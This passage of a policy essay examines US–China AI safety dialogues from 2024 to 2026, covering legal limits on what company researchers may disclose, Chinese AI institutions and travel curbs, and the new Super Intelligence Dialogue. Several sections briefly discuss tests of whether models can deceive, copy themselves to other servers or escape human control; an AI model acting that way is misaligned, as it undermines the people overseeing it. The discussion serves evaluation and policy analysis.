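| Scientists' dialogue, Beijing, March 2024 | Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI | Tsinghua, Peking University, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of AI | Met senior Chinese officials on the second day | Statement on red lines |
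| Official talks, Geneva, 14 May 2024 | None named | None named | About nine a side | Separate summaries, no agreement |
| Military AI dialogue, Thailand, May 2024 (press report only) | None named | None named | Former American officials | Work on testing standards, outcome not reported |
| Scientists' dialogue, Venice, September 2024 | Anthropic and Zhipu, one each | Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Policymakers joined on the second day | Statement on emergency plans, safety assurance and verification |

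The Venice talks are the only ones known to have included researchers from frontier companies in both countries, and those researchers could not commit their employers. In Geneva in 2023, American company staff met Chinese institutions. In Beijing the following spring, Chinese company staff signed a statement, but no American company staff did. As far as anyone has reported, the officials who could commit the two governments met without company staff from either country.

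Even so, the two governments reached one agreement on AI risk in 2024, when Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle months earlier, though that does not show that the presidents got it from them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Neither government had to reveal anything about its AI systems to endorse the principle.

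Retired officers and policy scholars were well qualified to discuss that subject, because it concerns who may order a launch. They know less about how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, which Singer wanted the governments to discuss first in 2026. He advised Washington to work with the AI companies to prepare for such talks, partly for their expertise and partly because officials might otherwise reveal a company's secrets without realising it.

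## 2024 to 2026: what company researchers are allowed to say

A researcher from an AI company is less likely than an official to reveal the company's secrets by mistake, but has more rules to follow. American laws on trade secrets, employment, exports, competition, share trading and private diplomacy can each restrict what the researcher tells Chinese counterparts, and no single office can waive all of these restrictions.

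### Trade secrets and the Linwei Ding case

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets means taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage means taking a secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or sponsors. The benefit need not be economic, and the maximum term is 15 years. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also allowed companies to sue in federal court.

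The espionage offence matters more for diplomacy, because many Chinese AI scientists work at state universities or state-backed institutes. A researcher who told one of them a company secret to build trust, with no financial motive, might not be guilty of theft but could still face an espionage charge.

Prosecutors brought both charges against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer (not the scholar Jeffrey Ding). According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he joined Google in 2019 and began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese technology start-up was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages, including material on the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said the company's documents described plans to copy and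 improve Google's computing platform, according to Business Today (2026). His lawyer argued that Google and the prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. She told the jury, "You can be a bad employee," and added that this was no crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the theft convictions, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two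 years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Chinese delegates therefore also have reason to be careful about what an American researcher tells them. Otherwise the case is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who said too much in a meeting, because Ding copied files in bulk to start a business. It does show that helping a Chinese company is not enough to prove espionage.

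### Employment agreements

An employer can act against a researcher who has committed no crime. Confidentiality agreements, which rest mainly on state contract law, often cover information beyond trade secrets, such as plans for future products or disagreements among staff. A researcher who breaks one can be fired and sued.

Some agreements also forbid criticism. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. Under an agreement like this, a researcher could describe a safety test but could not add that managers had ignored the results. Listeners who knew about the agreement would have good reason to discount the researcher's praise of the company.

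Whistleblower laws offer company researchers little help in talks with another country. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but neither law covers conversations with Chinese scientists.

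### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under a 2018 law, treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in a meeting room in California. This is called a deemed export. The regulations also cover releases to foreign nationals abroad, so moving the meeting to Geneva doesn't avoid them. A conversation can count as a release, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

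The regulations do not apply to published information, which includes anything on a public website or in a talk at a conference open to the interested public. They also exempt "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not work that a company holds back for commercial reasons. Unofficial talks are useful because they are private, but a remark at a closed meeting does not count as publication and so is not exempt on that ground. A company could therefore need a licence to explain a result privately to a Chinese expert a week before legally publishing it on its website.

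Whether a conversation needs an export license depends on the subject and the listener. The Commerce Department controls technology for advanced chips, among other things. In January 2025 it also issued a rule to control the weights of the largest unpublished models (the numbers a model learns in training), but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

What an American researcher may share can depend on who employs the listener. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk. Many of them cannot receive any technology covered by its export regulations, however ordinary, without a licence. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of AI that March. Zhipu was not yet on the list when Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu signed the Venice statement. An American researcher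 who met Tang while Zhipu is listed would have to be much more careful about discussing unpublished work.

The Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work on technical standards with Chinese entities, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. The exemptions cover standards that the participants intend to publish, so some technical discussions are legally safer in a standards body than in a private dialogue.

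### Antitrust, securities law and the Logan Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Explaining a safety test to a competitor is unlikely to break the law. Sharing plans for prices, release dates or computing capacity is riskier, and companies that agreed to delay their next models could be accused of restricting supply, even if they did it for safety. The law also applies within a delegation, so staff from OpenAI and Google would have to watch what they told each other. But companies can generally lobby governments together, so they could jointly ask for a limit that would be legally risky to agree on among themselves.

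Securities law is a smaller obstacle. Regulation FD, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, bars public companies from giving important news to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. It applies mainly to senior officials and staff who deal with investors, so a Microsoft researcher talking to a professor would rarely break it. But an unexpected result from an unreleased model could move a share price, and insider trading laws would apply if someone traded on a tip. Company lawyers may therefore want to approve the researcher's remarks even when Regulation FD does not apply.

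The Logan Act of 1799 forbids American citizens from dealing with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Congress passed the act after George Logan, a private citizen, tried to make peace with France. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. Nobody charged Cochran's group over its seismic stations in Kazakhstan. A researcher who explains how a model works faces little risk under the act, but one who urged Chinese officials to resist American export controls would come closer to violating it.

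### Permission for nuclear facts and for AI facts

Restricted Data was harder to discuss than most AI research, but it was easier to know whom to ask for permission. The American experts at Geneva in 1958 could ask the officer travelling with them, or Washington, while an AI researcher may need permission from several places.

| Limit | Legal source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Economic Espionage Act, Defend Trade Secrets Act | The company that owns the secret |
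| Confidentiality and non-disparagement | Employment and exit agreements, under state law | The company that is party to the agreement |
| Deemed exports | Export Administration Regulations | The Commerce Department, by granting a licence |
| Agreements between competitors | Sherman Act | Nobody completely, though the Justice Department can state that it does not plan to sue |
| Selective disclosure | Regulation FD | The company, by telling the public at the same time |
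| Unauthorised diplomacy | Logan Act | The federal government |

Each company can release only its own secrets, so a government that wanted to explain how American companies test their models would have to persuade each one separately. Each disclosure would need both the company's consent and any export licence required.

An AI company can remove most of the limits on discussing its own research by publishing it, but that would also give the research to competitors and criminals. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos did not have this option, because publishing a warhead design would not have made it legal to discuss.

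### How much the companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses, including frontier AI and less capable systems. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern how people obtain and use it. The team asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information itself for six of the 13, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

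The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 36.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators and required more useful information for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. A company's score could therefore drop even if it published as much as before, but some companies had stopped disclosing things they once published. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, with OpenAI losing 14 points and Meta 29.

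For talks about safety, the details are more useful than the total, because disclosing a model's water use counts as much toward the total as disclosing a test of its risks. Companies usually publish some safety test results but often leave out the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much of its training data overlaps with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

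Wan and colleagues attribute the differences in secrecy between companies mainly to how much each one values transparency. The law does not explain most of this secrecy. IBM faces the same American laws as OpenAI, though it has less to lose from openness because it does not compete to build the most capable models.

### What rivals could discuss

Guest and Williams, who wrote the IAPS guide to topics for unofficial talks, looked for subjects that would neither spread dangerous know-how nor reveal what a side's models could do. They had no data on past leaks, so they considered whether a useful discussion of each subject would require unpublished technical details or facts about capabilities. Red lines, lessons from regulation and the ways an AI accident might happen usually require neither. They also recommended a few kinds of technical research, such as detecting when a model behaves abnormally,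 because such research does little to make the model more useful. Training a model with human feedback is a less suitable topic because it can make the model both safer and more useful.

Guest and Williams were willing to share methods for testing whether a model could escape human control, but not for testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. Testers often have to get a model to show its most dangerous abilities, and a rival could use the same technique to build a weapon. The division between these tests is not clear-cut, because a model may need hacking skills to copy itself to someone else's server. Guest and Williams also concede that tests of whether a model can act independently could help people build more capable AI agents.

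Even a remark that seems harmless can reveal information about a company's models. If a researcher mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its newest model is close to posing it. A sudden increase in precautions could give the same impression. A detailed account of an audit might reveal how the company designed or trained the model.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered joint research as well as conversation. They judged four areas against four risks: advancing AI everywhere, helping a rival catch up, exposing other sensitive information, and giving someone a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Two areas looked most suitable:

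- Verification, meaning ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model
- Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident

They thought shared infrastructure and joint work on model testing would be harder, but did not rule them out. Like Guest and Williams, they worried about techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful in tests but also makes models better at many tasks. Verification is also risky, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about its chips and security. They give reasoned judgements about the risks but do not weigh them against the benefits.

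Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and other bodies. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two team members separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion. They found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using it to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities and model testing, and weak on information disclosure, which matters most here.

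Two countries' concerns about AI can overlap moderately and still differ greatly in substance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its tests under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much more a model would help someone make a chemical weapon than the internet already does. Researchers could agree to compare their chemical tests and then find that one side had checked whether models produce forbidden text, while the other had measured how much they help someone make a weapon.

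The American sample is also dated and narrow. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch and only 22 from AI companies. Many of the executive branch passages came from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Even where documents agree on a subject, a researcher may not be allowed to discuss it in detail.

All three studies suggest that general rules and procedures are easier to discuss than the techniques behind dangerous tests. The studies are not fully independent, because Siddiqui was a lead author of both 2025 papers, and Guest and Williams thank him for his advice.

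### Answering the question about model testing

These limits determine how an American company researcher at a closed meeting could answer the Chinese delegate's question about testing whether a model can help an attacker.

The researcher could explain much of the method from published work. Testers give the model practice systems with known weaknesses, count how many it breaks into, and repeat the test without the usual safeguards to see the most it can do. The researcher could also quote any results and danger thresholds the company has published, and discuss what would make such a test fair.

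An unreleased model's scores would be confidential, as would the number of attempts it needed and any safeguards that failed. The company could approve their release, but its lawyers would still have to consider export controls. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A score alone probably doesn't qualify, but an explanation of how the testers got the model to perform so well might. The company might not need a licence to give that explanation to a professor whose university is not on the Entity List, but would probably need one to give it to an employee of Zhipu, which is on the list.

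Some of the tools used in the tests could be under export control whoever the listener was. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of certain software for creating or controlling hacking tools, along with the know-how to develop it. The rules on know-how exempt information exchanged to report a security flaw or respond to an attack. The researcher might therefore be free to warn the delegate about a flaw the model had found, but need a licence to hand over the software that helped find it.

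If the delegate asked about nuclear weapons instead of hacking, some of the findings could be Restricted Data. Only the US government could then release them, even if the company had built the model and run the test.

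## 2025 and 2026: who speaks for Chinese AI

The Chinese delegate who put that question to an American researcher would probably not work for an AI company. Public accounts of the talks in 2023 and 2024 mention nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and most of the Chinese scientists came from universities and state-backed institutes. They look like successors to the Soviet academicians at Geneva and Pugwash, who attended with their government's permission and could report back to it. But some of those academicians, such as Igor Tamm, had worked on the bomb, whereas private companies build most of China's leading AI models.

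### The companies and their government

DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had about 130 employees in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, and the start-up Moonshot makes Kimi. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and its investors include state-backed funds.

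Privately owned Chinese AI companies can still have close ties to the government. After DeepSeek's R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Officials reportedly also began helping to decide who could invest in DeepSeek.

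Still, the companies and the government sometimes want different things. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz points out that Chinese AI companies want to buy Nvidia's chips and that Chinese regulators have stopped them. In April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca 2026) reports that Beijing also kept Manus's co-founders from leaving China. KB-11, the Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, belonged to the state, so the Soviet government never had to block its sale to an American company.

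Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, both backed by the government, train their own models and test other developers' models. Tsinghua has foreign policy scholars at its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and computer scientists elsewhere in the university. The most prominent computer scientist is Andrew Yao, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so a Tsinghua professor is closer to the state than a Berkeley professor is.

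### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit China attended. In June 2024, Chinese scientists at a conference in Beijing spoke in favour of China having one too, and in July the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that made it look as if they already were. The association launched in Paris in February 2025, during an international AI summit.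 It was a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between the competing groups.

The members that Singer and colleagues discuss are universities, government-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, and none is a private AI company. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development.

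The association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 employees. The association used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who leads CISS, wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear which ministry had given it. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

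The association's leading figures have more influence than the association itself. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise. In April 2025 the party's top leaders held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues think the association may be influencing the leadership, though officials could have reached the same view without it. That July the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

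The association cannot make promises for the companies, but seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. Few have made similar promises abroad. 01.AI and MiniMax joined Zhipu as signatories of the international commitments during the Paris summit. A foreign negotiator who wanted to know whether DeepSeek would keep a promise might therefore learn more from the alliance than from the association.

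### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Some of the state-backed institutes have technical knowledge of their own. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. The researchers set two thresholds for each danger, a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at which a developer should stop work on a model or withdraw it.

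No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the one for biological and chemical weapons. The hacking result is now badly out of date. Singer notes that by May 2026 the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

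Singer also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his own company's. Clark had little reason to flatter a Chinese institute, since Anthropic has supported strict controls on chip exports to China. His remark suggests that the laboratory's staff could hold a serious conversation with American testers. It is weaker evidence that the results are right, because researchers in both countries use many of the same published methods and could make the same mistakes. The laboratory tested models that developers had already released, but the most urgent questions in talks may concern models that are still secret.

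Chinese companies may not have better answers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that their testing for extreme risks was "nowhere near the level" of American companies' testing. He said Chinese companies have to satisfy so many government rules that they do little voluntary testing, while American companies have had fewer rules and more time for it. Many of the Chinese rules concern politically sensitive content. A DeepSeek engineer would know how the company's model works, but a tester in Shanghai might know more about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

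Shanghai AI Laboratory can also influence policy through its head, Zhou Bowen, who leads a working group on technical standards for AI safety that China set up in early 2026. The group could turn an idea from a foreign meeting into a Chinese standard, though companies would still have to implement it.

### Permission to travel

The Chinese government increasingly decides which AI experts may go abroad. In early 2025, officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by the Taipei Times (2025). The officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets about China's progress, or that Washington would have them detained as bargaining chips, as the officials believed had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. There was no formal ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that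 the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Those who went anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

Later that month, news outlets reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of important DeepSeek staff, especially researchers, so they could not leave China without approval. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* connects this with tighter government rules, but The Decoder found no confirmation of whether the government or the company had ordered it. DeepSeek had its own reasons to restrict travel, because competitors wanted to hire its researchers.

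By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun to require some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad, according to *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer. China had long restricted travel by its nuclear scientists and the executives of state-owned firms, but not by private employees.

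According to a further Bloomberg report, summarised in September by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？* for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. These reports rely on unnamed sources. The restrictions are not a complete ban, and nobody outside the government knows how many people they cover.

The government has published one part of the system. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026, the government has been able to stop people from leaving China if it suspects them of breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that could threaten industrial or technological security.

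If a DeepSeek researcher on the approval list came to a meeting in Geneva, the other participants could assume Chinese officials had agreed to the trip. They would treat the researcher's presence as a signal from Beijing, much as the Americans did with Soviet scientists. Organisers could avoid the travel problem by meeting in China, as Hecker's group did when Chinese nuclear experts could no longer travel freely.

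### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

China is also tightening its rules on what its experts may share. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI. Prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

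China's draft AI export controls would cover a company that installs abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not one that lets foreigners use the model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The list of restricted technologies is not final, but exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

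As under American law, a researcher could discuss a published paper more safely than an unpublished result. The exemption should cover a good deal of Chinese work, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models. But publishing weights does not reveal which safety tests a company ran or what problems it found. Despite their open models, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the same middle group as OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2025 transparency index.

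China's rules on technology exports cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. It is unclear whether a remark at an unofficial meeting would count. China can now bar people from leaving the country on suspicion of a violation alone, so a careful researcher might say nothing about unpublished work even if a lawyer thought discussing it was allowed.

### Soviet academicians or American companies

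The case for comparing Chinese speakers with Soviet academicians rests on government permission and access to officials. Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet Academy's vice-president, got his government's approval for the seismic stations within a week. Fu Ying and Xue Lan also have access to senior officials, and the association they support exists to speak for China abroad. The new travel rules extend government control to company staff, in some cases with restrictions like those on nuclear scientists. Since the government decides whether an engineer may travel, it can presumably also ask that engineer to brief a professor who is going to Geneva.

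University scientists may also know more about company work than their titles suggest, as some Soviet academicians did about weapons. Tang Jie works for Zhipu as well as Tsinghua, and Yao's undergraduate programme has trained people who went on to leading Chinese AI start-ups.

The opposing view is that China has the same problem as the United States, because private companies built the models and their staff are mostly absent from the talks. The travel rules could make this worse by keeping the best-informed people at home. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected Chinese opinions on the talks announced in May 2026. It quoted Fu Ying and scholars from Tsinghua, Fudan University and state think tanks, but nobody from a company. However, the newsletter chose whom to quote, and company staff may have been advising officials in private.

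The Soviet comparison is right about who gives permission to speak, but it exaggerates what the permitted speakers know. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba routinely gives its unpublished test results to the scholars who meet foreigners. Beijing could probably obtain such results more easily than Washington, since it has more power over its companies. But if Sheehan is right about how little Chinese companies test, there may be few results to obtain. On extreme risks, the US government may know more about its companies' models than the Chinese government knows about DeepSeek's, because CAISI has agreements to evaluate advanced models from five American companies.

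### When American company staff meet Chinese scholars

The American side has supplied most of the technical knowledge, and the Chinese side most of the political access. Suppose a tester from Anthropic meets a scholar from CISS. The tester can explain how Anthropic measures a model's hacking ability, as far as the company and US law allow. The scholar can pass this on to people who advise the Chinese leadership, but cannot say how DeepSeek's newest model performed on a similar test. If the scholar asks whether Washington would accept a Chinese testing method or relax its chip controls, the tester cannot answer for the government.

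Washington might object that this transfers know-how in only one direction, as critics of the nuclear laboratory exchanges did in the 1990s, and Beijing might object that American companies are setting the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange testing methods and reports of safety incidents, but on equal terms. In a May 2026 article quoted by Concordia AI, she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into procedures that the United States alone had defined.

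Organisers could reduce the mismatch by inviting people who do similar jobs. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises on AI-related risks. Testers from Shanghai AI Laboratory would suit the exchanges better than her centre's foreign policy scholars, who could help more with the exercises. American law would complicate some of these meetings. The Beijing Academy of AI is on the US Entity List, and Singer and colleagues warn that the listing could also hinder contact with the association's other members.

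An unequal exchange could still be worthwhile. Sheehan argues that the United States should want Chinese testing to improve, because what Chinese models can do matters even if American ones are ahead. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, added in the same conversation that criminals in China or elsewhere could misuse a powerful Chinese model. Sheehan would share fairly general information about how to test for extreme risks and leave each country to test its own models. He concedes that specialists disagree about how much they can safely explain.

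## 2026: the official dialogue on AI and the companies' own statements

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, with their trade negotiators in charge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Nobody who builds or tests AI models appears in public accounts of their talks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made their case separately, at the United Nations. AI companies gave conflicting accounts of how fast the technology was advancing.

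### From Beijing to New York

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed there to start government talks on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that Bessent became the main American voice on the subject partly because the White House had lost its AI coordinator. David Sacks had left that job in March for an advisory role.

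Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. That was easier to agree on than a limit on either country's own models. He also predicted a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI, and disclosed that officials were consulting both companies about release dates. Bessent, who would negotiate with Beijing, therefore knew something about unreleased models and could discuss it on television without an employer's permission, though it is unclear how much he could have said about how those models behaved.

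The White House announced that 16 business leaders would travel to Beijing. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was not on the list but boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska. Some observers took his presence as a hint about chip sales. Huang had a large commercial interest in American export controls, and he could not describe OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety tests.

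Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua, hoped the governments would prepare better than in 2024. On a Brookings podcast, he called the Biden administration's one attempt "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The preparations in 2026 also looked confused from outside. On 7 September two sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead mid-September talks devoted entirely to AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). A White House official replied that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September."

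Both accounts turned out to be partly right. On 20 September, Bessent and He discussed AI during a round of trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names only Bessent, He and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and gives AI one sentence despite its headline. Neither government appears to have published a list of the accompanying advisers, so a tester from CAISI or a scientist from a Chinese institute could have attended.

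China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations and said the follow-up would take place there too, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. This meant that two negotiators who already knew each other and had access to their presidents handled the AI talks. It also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, which makes it easier for either side to hold back on one to gain something on the other.

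### The September agreement

Xi arrived in Washington later that week. On the morning of their summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump's treasury secretary had just proposed a new system in New York for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Standing next to Trump a few hours later, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control. He also said the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

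Bessent's idea went ahead despite the president's post. Late on 25 September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a channel for SI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

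The two sides described their agreement in different words. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published two months later by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes Xi as talking about artificial intelligence and only Trump as talking about super intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also set a limit on the dialogue, saying it must not "drift toward global governance".

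CNA's *What corporate China’s absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says* (2026) reports that many American executives attended the state dinner, while Xi brought his economic officials but not China's business leaders. The dinner was not a negotiation, but it gave American companies a chance to talk to senior Chinese officials that Chinese companies did not have with Trump's officials.

### Whether the November exchange took place

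In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit, to be held in Shenzhen alongside an Asia-Pacific economic meeting, would advance the SI Dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A serious comparison would need to include people who run such tests.

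The White House listed 17 people as travelling with Trump, none of them an AI specialist. The list, printed in Stanton (2026), *Trump Asia trip*, includes the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce, a speechwriter and the chief of protocol, but not Kratsios or anyone from CAISI. Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that Elon Musk, whose businesses include AI, would join the trip, but he was not on the list either. Specialists could have travelled separately.

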